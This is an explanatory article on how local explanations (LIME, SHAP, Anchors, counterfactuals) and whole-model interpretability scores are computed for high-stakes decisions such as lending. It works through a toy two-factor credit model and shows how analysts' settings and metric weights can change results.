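# Interpretability scores and explanations of single decisions in high-stakes machine learning: what they measure and what they fail to show

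## How an explanation of a single decision is produced

Lenders, employers and hospitals use machine-learning models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a treatment. These models are programs that derive their own rules from past cases, and the rules are often far too large for anybody to read. Researchers have offered two kinds of tool for holding the models to account. The first is the local explanation, an account of why a model gave a particular output for a single case. The second is a number, either an interpretability score, which rates how understandable the whole model is, or a faithfulness metric, which measures how well an explanation holds up when tested against the model's behaviour. What an auditor or regulator can conclude from any of these depends a lot on how it is computed.

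When a bank refuses someone a loan, several people may want an explanation, each for different reasons. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) lists three aims the applicant may have: to understand the decision, to find grounds for contesting it, and to learn what to change before applying again. The bank's validators, the staff who test its models, mostly want to know whether the model relies on an irrelevant feature. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) cites a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number happened to predict the outcome. A model that relies on such a coincidence does well in testing and then fails in use. An outside auditor has reason to doubt whether the bank's stated reasons are the real ones. A regulator has to judge whether the bank understands its own model and, in some places,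 whether it has met a legal duty to give customers reasons.

According to *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, customers mainly need a local explanation, while developers, validators and regulators are more concerned with a global one, an account of how the model behaves across all cases. The best-known methods, however, are local. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest explaining a small set of representative cases so that the reader can build up a picture of the model. They also point out that a feature can matter a great deal overall but hardly at all for one applicant, or the other way round, so the picture may need many cases.

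Some models, called interpretable models, need no separate explanation because they are simple enough for a person to follow their calculations. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) counts linear and logistic regression, decision trees and lists of rules as interpretable, and compares them to the scoring systems that doctors already use. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) states that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". But a linear model in which thousands of features contribute is hard to follow, even though anyone can look up each weight. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite an estimate that people can take in only about seven rules.

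For everything larger there is the post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure computes after the fact. The four methods below are all of this kind. They can all treat the model as a black box: the analyst submits cases, reads off the outputs, and never has to look inside. (The vocabulary is a mess, incidentally. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "interpretability" for understanding a model's inner workings and "explainability" for justifying its output, and note that the US standards institute NIST has the two words roughly the other way round.)

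An explanation produced by a separate procedure can misrepresent the model, and a reader may not notice. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person, faithful or not. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, describe a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma, probably because hospitals had treated those patients fastest. A faithful explanation of one such prediction would list asthma as a reason for the low risk, which a doctor would find absurd. An explanation that left asthma out would seem much more plausible, and the hospital would go on using the model.

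### A model small enough to check by hand

A toy example lets us compare the methods against a known answer. A lender's model, $f$, takes two yes/no risk factors, high debt and a missed payment. The factors are independent, and each is present in half of all applicants. The risk score is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise, and the lender refuses applicants who score above 0.5.

| High debt | Missed payment | Share of applicants | Score | Decision |
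|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1/4 | 1 | refuse |
| yes | no | 1/4 | 0 | accept |
| no | yes | 1/4 | 0 | accept |
| no | no | 1/4 | 0 | accept |

Model $f$ is interpretable because its entire rule is to refuse people who have both factors and accept everyone else. The applicant who wants an explanation has both factors.

### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016. It replaces the complicated model with a surrogate, a simple model fitted to imitate it, and asks only that the imitation be good near the case in question. The steps are:

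1. Describe the case in pieces a person can understand, such as the presence of a word in a text or the fact that income lies in a certain range.
2. Make a few thousand perturbed copies of the case by changing pieces at random.
3. Submit every copy to the model and record the output.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original case.
5. Fit a linear model with few terms to the weighted copies, and report its coefficients.

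In symbols, LIME looks for

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\; L(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

where $G$ is the set of permitted surrogates, $\pi_x$ is the weighting by nearness to the case $x$, $L$ is the surrogate's weighted squared error against the model, and $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity. For text, the penalty is a simple cap on the number of words in the explanation. The result is a feature attribution, meaning a list that gives each input (each feature) a number for its share in the output.

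An early success shows why such explanations are appealing. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was right on 94% of held-out posts, and a validator who saw only that figure would have approved it. But LIME's explanation of one prediction put the weight on words like "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

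Loan data come as a table, and the public LIME software makes further choices for tables, which Garreau and von Luxburg describe from its default code. The software cuts each continuous feature into four ranges that hold equal shares of the training data. To build a perturbed case, it picks one of the four ranges at random for each feature and draws a value inside that range. Because it does this for each feature separately, age and income are unrelated in the perturbed cases even if they rise together in the real data. A perturbed case that falls outside the applicant's own range on $m$ features gets the weight $e^{-m/2\nu^2}$. The kernel width $\nu$ controls how quickly the weight falls as $m$ grows, and Garreau and von Luxburg give its default as $\sqrt{0.75\,d}$ for $d$ features. The software draws 5,000 cases and fits the surrogate by ridge regression, which is least squares with a small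 penalty on large coefficients.

The ranges an applicant falls into are the only information about the applicant that affects the explanation. Two applicants in the same ranges therefore get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model gives them quite different scores.

For model $f$, there are only four possible perturbed applicants, all equally frequent. The copy that matches the applicant has weight 1, the two that differ in one factor have weight $q=e^{-1/2\nu^2}$, which is between 0 and 1, and the one that differs in both has weight $q^2$. Garreau and von Luxburg derive a general formula for LIME's coefficients with many samples and no penalty. Here it gives each factor a coefficient of $1/(1+q)$, with an intercept of $-1/(1+q)^2$.

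With a very wide kernel, $q$ is close to 1 and all four applicants count the same. The surrogate is then

$$-\tfrac14+\tfrac12\,(\text{high debt})+\tfrac12\,(\text{missed payment}).$$

This surrogate gives the refused applicant a score of 3/4 where the true score is 1. It gives applicants with one factor 1/4 and those with neither −1/4, where the true score is 0 for both. Every score is off by a quarter because a sum of separate terms cannot express "only if both". At the default kernel width, each factor gets a coefficient of about 0.58 and the refused applicant's surrogate score is about 0.83. With a very narrow kernel, the coefficients approach 1, and the surrogate fits the refused applicant and both one-factor neighbours almost exactly. It then gives the applicant with neither factor about −1 instead of 0, but this adds almost nothing to the fitting error because that applicant's weight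 is nearly zero.

So one model and one applicant can yield 0.5, 0.58 or almost 1 for high debt, all from correct use of the method, because the numbers measure different things. The wide kernel compares the average score of applicants who have the factor with that of applicants who don't (1/2 against 0). The narrow kernel measures how much this applicant's score changes if only that factor is removed (it drops by 1). Every version correctly shows the two factors as equally harmful. But the explanation gives the coefficients without the intercept, and someone who reads "high debt +0.5, missed payment +0.5" will probably guess that one factor alone gets an applicant halfway to the top score, when it actually leaves the score at 0.

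Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They proposed measuring the surrogate's fit and showing the figure to the user. *ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes how even a good fit can mislead when the applicant is far from the decision boundary, the line where acceptances turn into refusals. Nearly all the perturbed copies then get the same decision, and a surrogate can reproduce every one of those decisions while putting its own boundary in the wrong place. *ABLE* instead searches for pairs of cases just on either side of the boundary and fits the surrogate to those. It fit better than LIME and three of its variants in 16 of 18 combinations of dataset and neural network. However, its surrogate describes the stretch of boundary closest to the applicant rather than the applicant's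 immediate surroundings.

### SHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), from Lundberg and Lee, also returns one number per feature. These numbers and a reference value add up exactly to the model's output for the case. *The Explanation Game* (2019) notes that the reference is typically either the model's average output or its output for a chosen baseline input. Padmanabhan and colleagues give a clinical example in which the average patient has a risk of 10% and this patient has a risk of 15%. Age contributes +2 percentage points, blood pressure +4 and current medication −1.

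The rule for splitting the difference comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how players who earn something jointly should share it, given a few conditions of fairness. SHAP puts features in the place of players. Imagine that the features of the case become known one at a time, in some order, and that each is credited with the change in the expected output when it arrives. A feature's Shapley value is its credit averaged over all possible orders:

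$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ features and $S$ is a group of features already known. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$ in a random order. The value function $v$ gives the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known.

For the refused applicant under model $f$, the value function has four entries:

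- With nothing known, the expected score is 1/4, the average over all applicants.
- With only the high debt known, it is 1/2, because half of such applicants have also missed a payment.
- With only the missed payment known, it is 1/2 as well.
- With both known, it is 1.

If high debt arrives first, it raises the expected score from 1/4 to 1/2 and earns 1/4. If it arrives second, it raises the score from 1/2 to 1 and earns 1/2. Both orders are equally likely, so high debt gets

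$$\phi_{\text{debt}}=\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac14+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac38.$$

The missed payment gets 3/8 by the same argument, and 1/4 + 3/8 + 3/8 = 1, the applicant's score.

The arithmetic is exact, but 3/8 is not the amount by which the score would fall if the applicant paid off the debt, as most people would assume. If nothing else changed, the score would fall by 1, to 0. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, found published applied work that mistakenly read a feature's attribution as the amount the prediction would change if the feature were raised by one unit. An accepted applicant with high debt and no missed payment has a score of 0, which SHAP breaks down as 1/4 + 1/8 − 3/8. High debt gets a positive share even though the score is zero. This is correct as a comparison with the average applicant, but it would be very confusing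 in a letter to a customer.

#### What "absent" means

The Shapley formula leaves one thing open. Most models can't run with a blank in place of a feature, so the analyst must decide what to put there when a feature is not yet known. There are two standard answers. The analyst can fill in the absent features from background data, a set of reference cases, without regard to the features already known:

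$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

where $x_S$ holds the applicant's known values and $X_{\bar S}$ the values drawn for the rest. Researchers call this the interventional or marginal version. The conditional version instead averages only over cases that share the applicant's known values:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the conditional formula. To simplify the computation, they suggested assuming that features are independent, which turns it into the marginal formula. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes the marginal version as the widely used one. In model $f$ the factors really are independent, so both formulas give 3/8.

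Real features are rarely independent, and then the choice between the marginal and conditional versions can change the explanation. Suppose a different lender's model ignores missed payments and gives a score of 1 whenever debt is high, and that the people with high debt in this population are exactly those who have missed a payment. For an applicant with both, the actual score is 1 and the average is 1/2, which leaves 1/2 to divide between the two factors. The marginal version gives all of it to high debt. The conditional version gives each factor 1/4, because knowing about the missed payment reveals the high debt, even though the model doesn't use missed payments.

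Which answer is more useful depends on the question. An auditor who wants to know which inputs the program uses should prefer the marginal one. Someone who suspects that debt is standing in for a characteristic the lender may not use would learn more from the conditional one, because it reflects how the features are related. Both have practical drawbacks. The marginal version, in this example, runs the model on people with high debt and a clean payment record, who don't exist, and a model's output on impossible cases may be close to meaningless. The conditional version needs an estimate of how the remaining features are distributed given every possible group of known ones, which Sarpong and Commey call intractable except in special cases. They report that the current recommendation for tables of data and models built from decision trees is to use the marginal version by default, and to discuss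 the conditional one where features have a built-in connection.

The background data matter just as much. An analyst may use a single reference case instead of a population. If the reference is an applicant with neither factor, the output of model $f$ starts at 0 and each factor gets 1/2. If the reference has high debt and no missed payment, high debt gets 0 and the missed payment gets 1. Sarpong and Commey analyze the same function, the product of two inputs, and conclude that each answer is valid for its own comparison. That seems mathematically right. It also means that a bank can emphasize payment records over debt by choosing a different reference, without changing the model.

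Advocates of SHAP often cite a uniqueness theorem. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one additive attribution satisfies three conditions. The numbers must sum to the output (local accuracy), absent features must get zero (missingness), and a feature must not lose credit if its contribution grows or stays the same whatever the other inputs are (consistency). The theorem is correct, but it applies only once the value function is fixed, and it gives no basis for choosing one. The unique attribution is 3/8 under one comparison and 1/2 under another.

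Exact Shapley values are generally impractical to compute for more than about twenty features, because the sum runs over every group of features and twenty features already form about a million groups. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) surveys the shortcuts, which include random sampling of feature groups and faster routines for particular types of model. The best-known general method, KernelSHAP, is LIME's regression without the complexity penalty and with a particular set of weights. Those weights force the surrogate to match the average score when no features are included and the applicant's own score when all of them are. A routine called TreeSHAP computes exact values quickly for models built from decision trees, but for most other models the reported numbers are estimates with sampling error.

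### Anchors

Two years after publishing LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) introduced a method in *Anchors* that does not assign a number to each feature. They were worried about how people apply an explanation of one case to the next. In LIME's explanation of why a model rated a short review as positive, the word "not" had a positive weight because the phrase was "not bad". A reader who applied that weight to a review containing "not good" would predict the wrong rating, and nothing in the explanation shows where it stops applying.

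An anchor is an if-then rule that is true of the case and nearly settles the decision on its own. Two numbers describe it. Precision is the share of cases satisfying the rule that get the same decision as the original case. Coverage is the share of all cases that satisfy the rule. (For a whole set of local explanations, the smallest share that any one of them covers is the set's locality.) A rule $A$ counts as an anchor for the case $x$ if

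$$\text{prec}(A)=\Pr\bigl[f(z)=f(x)\mid z\text{ satisfies }A\bigr]\ \ge\ \tau$$

for cases $z$ drawn from a perturbation distribution, and among the rules that pass, the method prefers the one with the greatest coverage. The authors set the threshold $\tau$ at 0.95.

Checking every possible rule would take too long, so the algorithm starts with an empty rule, which applies to everybody, and adds one condition at a time. At each stage it keeps the ten most precise candidates. It estimates their precision by drawing more perturbed cases and running the model on them, and it spends most of its draws on the candidates that are hardest to tell apart. Because these estimates come from samples, the guarantee is probabilistic. With the paper's settings, the rule reaches the threshold with 95% confidence.

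For the refused applicant under model $f$, the empty rule has precision 1/4, since a quarter of applicants get the same decision. "High debt" alone has precision 1/2, as does "missed payment" alone. Only "high debt and missed payment" reaches the 0.95 threshold, with precision 1 and coverage 1/4. This is the best result of any method so far, because the rule states exactly when $f$ refuses, but it implies nothing about the other three quarters of applicants. The result also depends heavily on the threshold. If the analyst lowered it to 0.5, "high debt" alone would qualify and would have higher coverage than the two-condition rule.

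The anchors paper has its own loan example, a model of 400 decision trees trained on data from the website Lending Club to predict which loans would go bad. In one anchor, a FICO credit score of 649 or less was enough for the prediction "bad loan". Another, for a good loan, required a FICO score between 649 and 699 and a loan between $5,400 and $10,000. Rules like these are easy to read, but how much of the model they describe varies widely. Across three types of model, the average anchor covered 17 to 29% of test cases in the lending data, and only 1 to 7% in data on people released from prison.

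Anchors get long close to the decision boundary. In one example from census data, the model gave a man a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000, and the anchor needed nine conditions, including his age bracket, race, occupation and country, which is close to a description of the man himself. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a complete description of the case is always a valid anchor but of little use, and they suggest that LIME may work better for predictions near the boundary. The Alan Turing Institute adds that the method has to divide continuous features into ranges, which creates arbitrary thresholds, and that it may find no suitable rule if the analyst demands too much precision.

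### Counterfactual explanations

The last method, counterfactual explanation, addresses an applicant's question about what to do next. It describes a changed version of the case, usually the nearest one, for which the decision would have been different. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, a bank refused a loan to an applicant with an annual income of £30,000 but would have offered one if the income had been £45,000. Under their definition, changing only the stated variables changes the output.

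For a yes/no decision $c$, Günther and colleagues write the search as

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \lVert\Delta\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad c(x+\Delta)\neq c(x),$$

that is, find the smallest change $\Delta$ that flips the decision. They call a solution a strong counterfactual. Practical software searches by trial and improvement and may stop at a point that flips the decision without being the nearest. They call any such point a weak counterfactual, and it supports a much weaker conclusion. A strong counterfactual guarantees that every case closer to the applicant gets the same decision as the applicant. A weak one establishes only that one other case gets a different decision.

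The refused applicant under model $f$ has two nearest counterfactuals. The lender would have accepted the applicant if either the high debt or the missed payment had been absent. Both counterfactuals are one change away, so distance gives no reason to prefer one. An applicant who hears only one will blame only the factor it changes, so showing both is better. Together with the anchor, the two counterfactuals fill in three of the four rows of the table for $f$, more than any single explanation does.

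The tie also matters for recourse, which is what a person can change to get a different decision. The applicant can pay down a debt but can't undo a missed payment. Wachter and colleagues argue that the nearest possible change is often not the most helpful one. They recommend giving several varied counterfactuals, chosen partly by which variables the person can alter. They also note that changing one variable can change others. A higher income may require a new job, which would change other entries on the form, but the simplest kind of counterfactual holds those entries fixed.

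A statement about income such as "£45,000 would have been enough" describes how the model's output depends on its inputs, and needs no theory of what causes people to default. It can therefore be true of the model even if income has no bearing on repayment. It applies only to the model in use on the day of the decision.

### What the analyst has to choose

Each method comes with settings. For the refused applicant, the results and the main choices behind them are these:

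| Method | Result for the refused applicant | Settings the analyst chooses |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | About 0.58 for each factor at the default width; anywhere from 0.5 to almost 1 at others | Ranges for continuous features; how to draw perturbed cases, and how many; kernel width; number of features to show |
| SHAP | 3/8 for each factor, starting from 1/4 | Marginal or conditional value function; background data; exact or estimated calculation, and the number of samples |
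| Anchors | "High debt and missed payment": precision 1, coverage 1/4 | Precision threshold; ranges; how to draw perturbed cases; number of candidate rules kept; statistical tolerance and confidence |
| Counterfactuals | No high debt, or no missed payment | Measure of distance; which features may change; how many counterfactuals to show; search procedure |

Whatever the method, the analyst must also decide which output to explain and what counts as one feature. In model $f$ the score is always 0 or 1, so the score and the decision are the same. A real credit model produces something like a probability of default. Padmanabhan and colleagues mention that software may plot SHAP values as probabilities or as log-odds, a stretched scale on which the same contributions have different sizes. As for features, five entries about past payments can appear in a chart as five small bars or one large one.

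For many of these settings there is no strong argument for any particular value. Lundberg and Lee describe LIME's weights as heuristic choices. "Anchors: High-Precision Model-Agnostic Explanations" calls its settings reasonable and leaves the question of how much they matter to future work. Many analysts probably keep the software's defaults, but that is also a choice, and different choices can lead to different explanations of the same refusal.

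Sarpong and Commey propose that anyone who publishes an attribution should report ten things with it, including the output being explained, the definition of a feature, the reference or background data, the value function or the method of drawing perturbed cases, the number of samples and the random seed, and the method's known failures in that setting. The checklist is for research papers, but a bank's validators could fill it in for a credit model without much trouble, and an auditor could reasonably ask for it. The reference case alone would be worth reporting, because without it "high debt 0, missed payment 1" and "1/2 each" are both correct Shapley reports on the same refusal by the same model.

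## How interpretability scores for whole models are built

A validator who has to choose between two credit models, or a supervisor who oversees hundreds of them, would like one number for each model rather than a pile of local explanations. Researchers don't agree on what an interpretability score should measure, so the published scores draw on very different inputs: the model's size, its accuracy, the opinions of experts, the output of LIME and SHAP, or thresholds that a compliance team has chosen. (Some researchers instead test how well people can predict a model's output, or count the operations they need to do it, and a separate family of metrics grades the explanations rather than the model.)

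### Counting the parts

The simplest scores count parts of the model. For a linear model, they count the features with non-zero coefficients, and for a decision tree, they count the nodes (splits and endpoints). Anyone with access to the model can do this without expert judgement. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) uses both counts in comparing sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets, and treats any coefficient smaller than $10^{-6}$ as zero.

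A count can also steer the training. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes algorithms that search a family of models $\mathcal F$ for the one that minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1[\,f\text{ misclassifies case } i\,]+\lambda\cdot\text{size}(f).$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the algorithm adds another rule only when the rule cuts the training error by at least one percentage point. The analyst picks $\lambda$ and so decides how much accuracy to give up for a shorter model.

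Counts are comparable only between models of the same kind, because ten tree nodes and ten coefficients are not equally easy to read. Billa and colleagues don't try to compare across kinds. Even two linear models can be hard to compare. In their tests, LASSO, which pushes small coefficients to zero, gave shorter models than ordinary linear regression. When they let LASSO also use squares and products of features, the models got longer and each term was harder to understand.

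The count also depends on how somebody writes the model down. Take model $f$ again, which gives a score of 1 only to applicants with both high debt and a missed payment. If the two factors take the values 0 and 1, the score is just their product, with one non-zero coefficient. If they take the values −1 and 1, which is also a common coding, the same score is

$$\tfrac14+\tfrac14\,(\text{debt})+\tfrac14\,(\text{missed})+\tfrac14\,(\text{debt}\times\text{missed}),$$

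with three coefficients and an intercept. As a decision tree, the model has five nodes.

Generalized additive models, which give each feature its own curve and add the curves up, have a related problem. People often recommend them as a compromise between simple and complex models because a reader can look at one curve at a time. But *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (John, 2025) describes several kinds of nonidentifiability, where different sets of curves fit equally well and the data don't determine which is right. If high debt and missed payments always occur together, as in the earlier SHAP example, one model could use only debt and another only missed payments, and both would give every applicant the same score. An interpretability score that counts parts would rate the two models equally, though they give the applicant completely different reasons. John argues for restraint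 in calling such models interpretable or suitable for safety-critical use. This seems right, because the terms in a short formula aren't necessarily the only possible ones.

### Weighted sums

*A New Method to Compare the Interpretability of Rule-based Algorithms* (Margot and Luta, 2020) combines three quantities, each between 0 and 1, into an interpretability score for algorithms that produce if-then rules.

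- Predictivity is $1-L(g)/L(h)$, where $L(g)$ is the model's error and $L(h)$ is the error of a naive baseline, such as always predicting the average.
- Stability compares the rule sets $R$ and $R'$ that the algorithm learns from two separate samples. It equals $2|R\cap R'|/(|R|+|R'|)$, after the analyst has sorted continuous values into ranges so that nearly identical rules match.
- Simplicity is $\ell_{\min}/\ell$. Here $\ell$ is the total number of conditions in the model's rules, and $\ell_{\min}$ is the same total for the shortest model in the comparison.

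The score is

$$I=\alpha_1\,(\text{predictivity})+\alpha_2\,(\text{stability})+\alpha_3\,(\text{simplicity}),\qquad \alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3=1.$$

The analyst computes the three quantities from the data but chooses the baseline, the ranges, the competing models and the weights. To keep things simple, Margot and Luta give each component a weight of one third, and they leave the best choice of weights to future work.

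That choice can settle the result. Here are two invented models:

| Model | Predictivity | Stability | Simplicity | Score, equal weights | Score, weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

Model B scores higher than model A when the three weights are equal. If stability and simplicity share the remaining weight equally, A overtakes B once predictivity's weight passes 0.6. A bank that already prefers one model can therefore choose a weight that looks reasonable and gives that model the higher score.

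The ranking of algorithms in Margot and Luta's own figures also depends on the weights. On a dataset about the performance of computer hardware, an algorithm called SIRUS scores 0.46 for predictivity, 1.00 for stability and 0.25 for simplicity. Its competitor RuleFit scores 0.95, 0.27 and 0.02. With equal weights, SIRUS comes first of five algorithms with 0.57 and RuleFit comes last with 0.41. With a weight of 0.8 for predictivity and 0.1 for each of the others, RuleFit comes first with 0.79 and SIRUS comes last with 0.49. Margot and Luta tried one alternative to equal weights, which gives less weight to components that vary more, and found very similar results. This is mildly reassuring, but they tested only one of many possible alternatives.

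The simplicity term also depends on which other models are in the comparison. Suppose the shortest model has 12 conditions, B has 15 and A has 40, which gives the 0.80 and 0.30 in the table. If a model with a single condition is added, B's simplicity falls to 1/15 and A's to 1/40. With equal weights, A then beats B by 0.51 to 0.49, although neither model has changed. Margot and Luta warn that the score makes sense only within the set of algorithms being compared. A supervisor who receives only "interpretability: 0.73" on a form could not apply that warning.

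They also concede that a hundred rules with one condition each and one rule with a hundred conditions count as equally simple. Most people would find the hundred short rules much easier to check.

I think the strangest ingredient, though, is accuracy.

 

Margot and Luta include accuracy in their interpretability score because people can have more confidence in an accurate model. That is reasonable, but it means a model can score as more interpretable by predicting better, even if its rules stay just as hard to read. Researchers also can't use such a score to test whether interpretability reduces accuracy, because the score already includes accuracy.

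The Composite Interpretability score leaves accuracy out. Atrey, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off*, built it to compare models that predict a product's star rating from the text of an Amazon review. Twenty experts rated six types of model from 1 (most interpretable) to 5 on simplicity, transparency and explainability. For model $m$ the score is

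$$IS_m=\sum_{c=1}^{3}0.2\,\frac{R_{m,c}}{R_{\max,c}}+0.4\,\frac{P_m}{P_{\max}},$$

where $R_{m,c}$ is the average rating on criterion $c$, $P_m$ is the number of parameters, and the denominators are the largest values among the models compared. A higher score means a less interpretable model. The results run from 0.20 for VADER, which looks words up in a list, through 0.22 for logistic regression and 0.57 for a small neural network, to 1.00 for the language model BERT.

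The parameter count has the largest weight but barely affects any score except BERT's. BERT has 183.7 million parameters and the next largest model, the small neural network, has 67,845, so the parameter term adds 0.4 to BERT's score and less than 0.001 to any other. If Atrey and colleagues had left BERT out, the neural network would have scored 1.00 instead of 0.57.

For every model except BERT, the score consists almost entirely of expert opinion. The experts rated types of model rather than individual trained models, so a logistic regression with three inputs gets the same ratings as one with three thousand. The score is closer to a survey of how experts regard each algorithm than to a measurement of interpretability.

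For a system with several parts, Atrey and colleagues add up the scores of the parts. They give each method of turning words into numbers a score of 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75, based on how interpretable researchers in the field commonly consider it. Naive Bayes, a simple probability model, scores 1.10 when it uses a word representation called Word2Vec. BERT on its own scores 1.00, because they add no separate score for its internal representation of words. Lower scores mean greater interpretability, so BERT ranks as more interpretable than Naive Bayes with Word2Vec, but probably few of the twenty experts would agree.

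Another approach keeps the components separate. Bischl and colleagues (2023) count the features a model uses, the interactions between them, and the features whose effects change direction. Their software then searches for a range of models that trade off low counts against accuracy. Someone still has to choose a model from that range, but the choice is at least visible.

### Indicators computed from explanations

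Some scores are computed from explanations. *Evaluating explainability for machine learning predictions using model-agnostic metrics* (Munoz, da Costa and colleagues, 2023), most of whose authors work at the company Holistic AI, proposes six indicators that require only the ability to run the model. Several of them start from feature importance. A common way to measure it, called permutation, is to shuffle one feature's values among the cases and record how much the model's error grows.

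After scaling the importances of $F$ features to add up to 1, the analyst can compute the spread ratio:

$$S_R=\frac{-\sum_{j=1}^{F} f_j\log f_j}{\log F}.$$

It is 0 if a single feature has all the importance and 1 if every feature has the same. Munoz and colleagues treat a low value as a sign that the model is easier to interpret. A companion indicator gives the smallest share of features that together hold 80% of the importance. The remaining four indicators measure:

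- how much the importances vary from case to case
- whether the ranking of features stays the same in different groups of predictions
- how close to a straight line the average effect of each feature is
- how well a decision tree of depth three can imitate the model.

The spread ratio doesn't measure how complicated a model's rule is. Model $f$ gets a 1, the worst possible value, because its two factors matter equally, even though its rule fits in one sentence. A model that used only income would get a perfect 0, even if it switched between acceptance and refusal at a hundred different income levels.

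The spread ratio also depends on how the importances are extracted. Munoz and colleagues compared logistic regression with gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, on the task of predicting from US census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. With permutation importances, gradient boosting had a spread ratio of 0.493 and logistic regression 0.723, so the more complex model looked easier to interpret. With importances from the depth-three imitation trees, gradient boosting had a ratio of 0.286 and logistic regression 0.241, so the simpler model did. A depth-three tree has at most seven splits, so its importances will be concentrated on a few features whatever model it imitates. Munoz and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics depend on the extraction method. An auditor who receives only the ratio, without knowing that method, can't tell which of the two models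 would score as easier to interpret.

Zhang, Chen and Tian (2025), in *A Method for Evaluating the Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, use agreement between explainers instead. They assume that LIME and SHAP should give similar results if a model is interpretable. Their data cover 6,471 bond issuers, of which 50 defaulted the following year, and sixteen features such as return on assets and the auditor's opinion. They average each feature's LIME coefficients over all test cases to get a vector $w$, do the same with SHAP values to get $z$, and take the cosine similarity:

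$$\text{score}=\frac{z\cdot w}{\lVert z\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}.$$

This is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The table also gives each model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter (0.5 is no better than guessing).

| | Logistic regression | Decision tree | Random forest | XGBoost |
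|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| LIME–SHAP similarity | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.14 | −0.02 |

Zhang and colleagues count it in the measure's favour that the order is what most people would expect, but logistic regression's place in that order depends on one feature, income growth. Its average SHAP value for logistic regression is 23.48, and no other feature's average exceeds 3.73 in absolute value. Without income growth, the same calculation from their published averages gives about −0.49, which would make logistic regression the least interpretable of the four models by a wide margin.

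Averaging SHAP values is also questionable because they measure departures from an average output, so they tend to cancel over a whole population. In model $f$, the SHAP values for high debt are 3/8, 1/8, −3/8 and −1/8 for the four types of applicant, which average to zero. In a real test set, any nonzero average may depend mostly on a few extreme cases.

Even if an analyst fixed all this and the two methods agreed closely, both could still be wrong, because they are closely related and may run the model on the same impossible applicants. Agreement can also be easy to reach. For the refused applicant under model $f$, LIME and SHAP each give the two factors equal numbers, so the similarity is a perfect 1, but the same model gets the worst possible spread ratio.

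Zhang and colleagues also compared the direction of each feature's effect with what financial theory predicts. By their LIME averages, the effects match the predicted direction for 5 of the 16 features in logistic regression, their most interpretable model, and for 12 in XGBoost, their least interpretable.

### Governance indices

A governance index describes a system in operation rather than a model on a test bench. Pathak (2026), in *TRACE*, defines "explainability debt" as the share of decisions that an operator can't explain to a required standard. For a decision $d$ and an explanation method $m$, the quality of the explanation is

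$$Q(d,m)=0.5\,EC+0.3\,CMC+0.2\,TS.$$

$EC$, explanation confidence, is the share of the variation in predictions that the top eight SHAP features cover. $CMC$, cross-method consistency, is the rank correlation between the feature orders from SHAP and LIME. $TS$, temporal stability, measures how similar the explanations of comparable decisions are from one week to the next. The debt score is then the fraction of $N$ sampled decisions for which even the best available explanation falls below a threshold $\tau$:

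$$EDS=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbf 1\Bigl[\max_m Q(d_i,m)<\tau\Bigr].$$

People choose the standard that a score must meet, though software computes the score's components. In Pathak's case study of a fraud-detection system that handles 50,000 transactions a day, the compliance team, outside lawyers, technical staff and business managers took four weeks to agree on thresholds of 0.75 in general and 0.90 for transactions above $10,000.

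Since the operator helps to set $\tau$, it can reduce its debt by lowering $\tau$ without improving any explanation. The quality formula also allows a decision to pass the 0.75 threshold when SHAP and LIME order the features in nearly unrelated ways. If confidence and stability are perfect, a rank correlation of only 0.17 is enough. No component checks an explanation against what the model computes, so an explanation that is concentrated and stable can pass even if it is wrong. Pathak lists the possibility of gaming the score as a question for future work.

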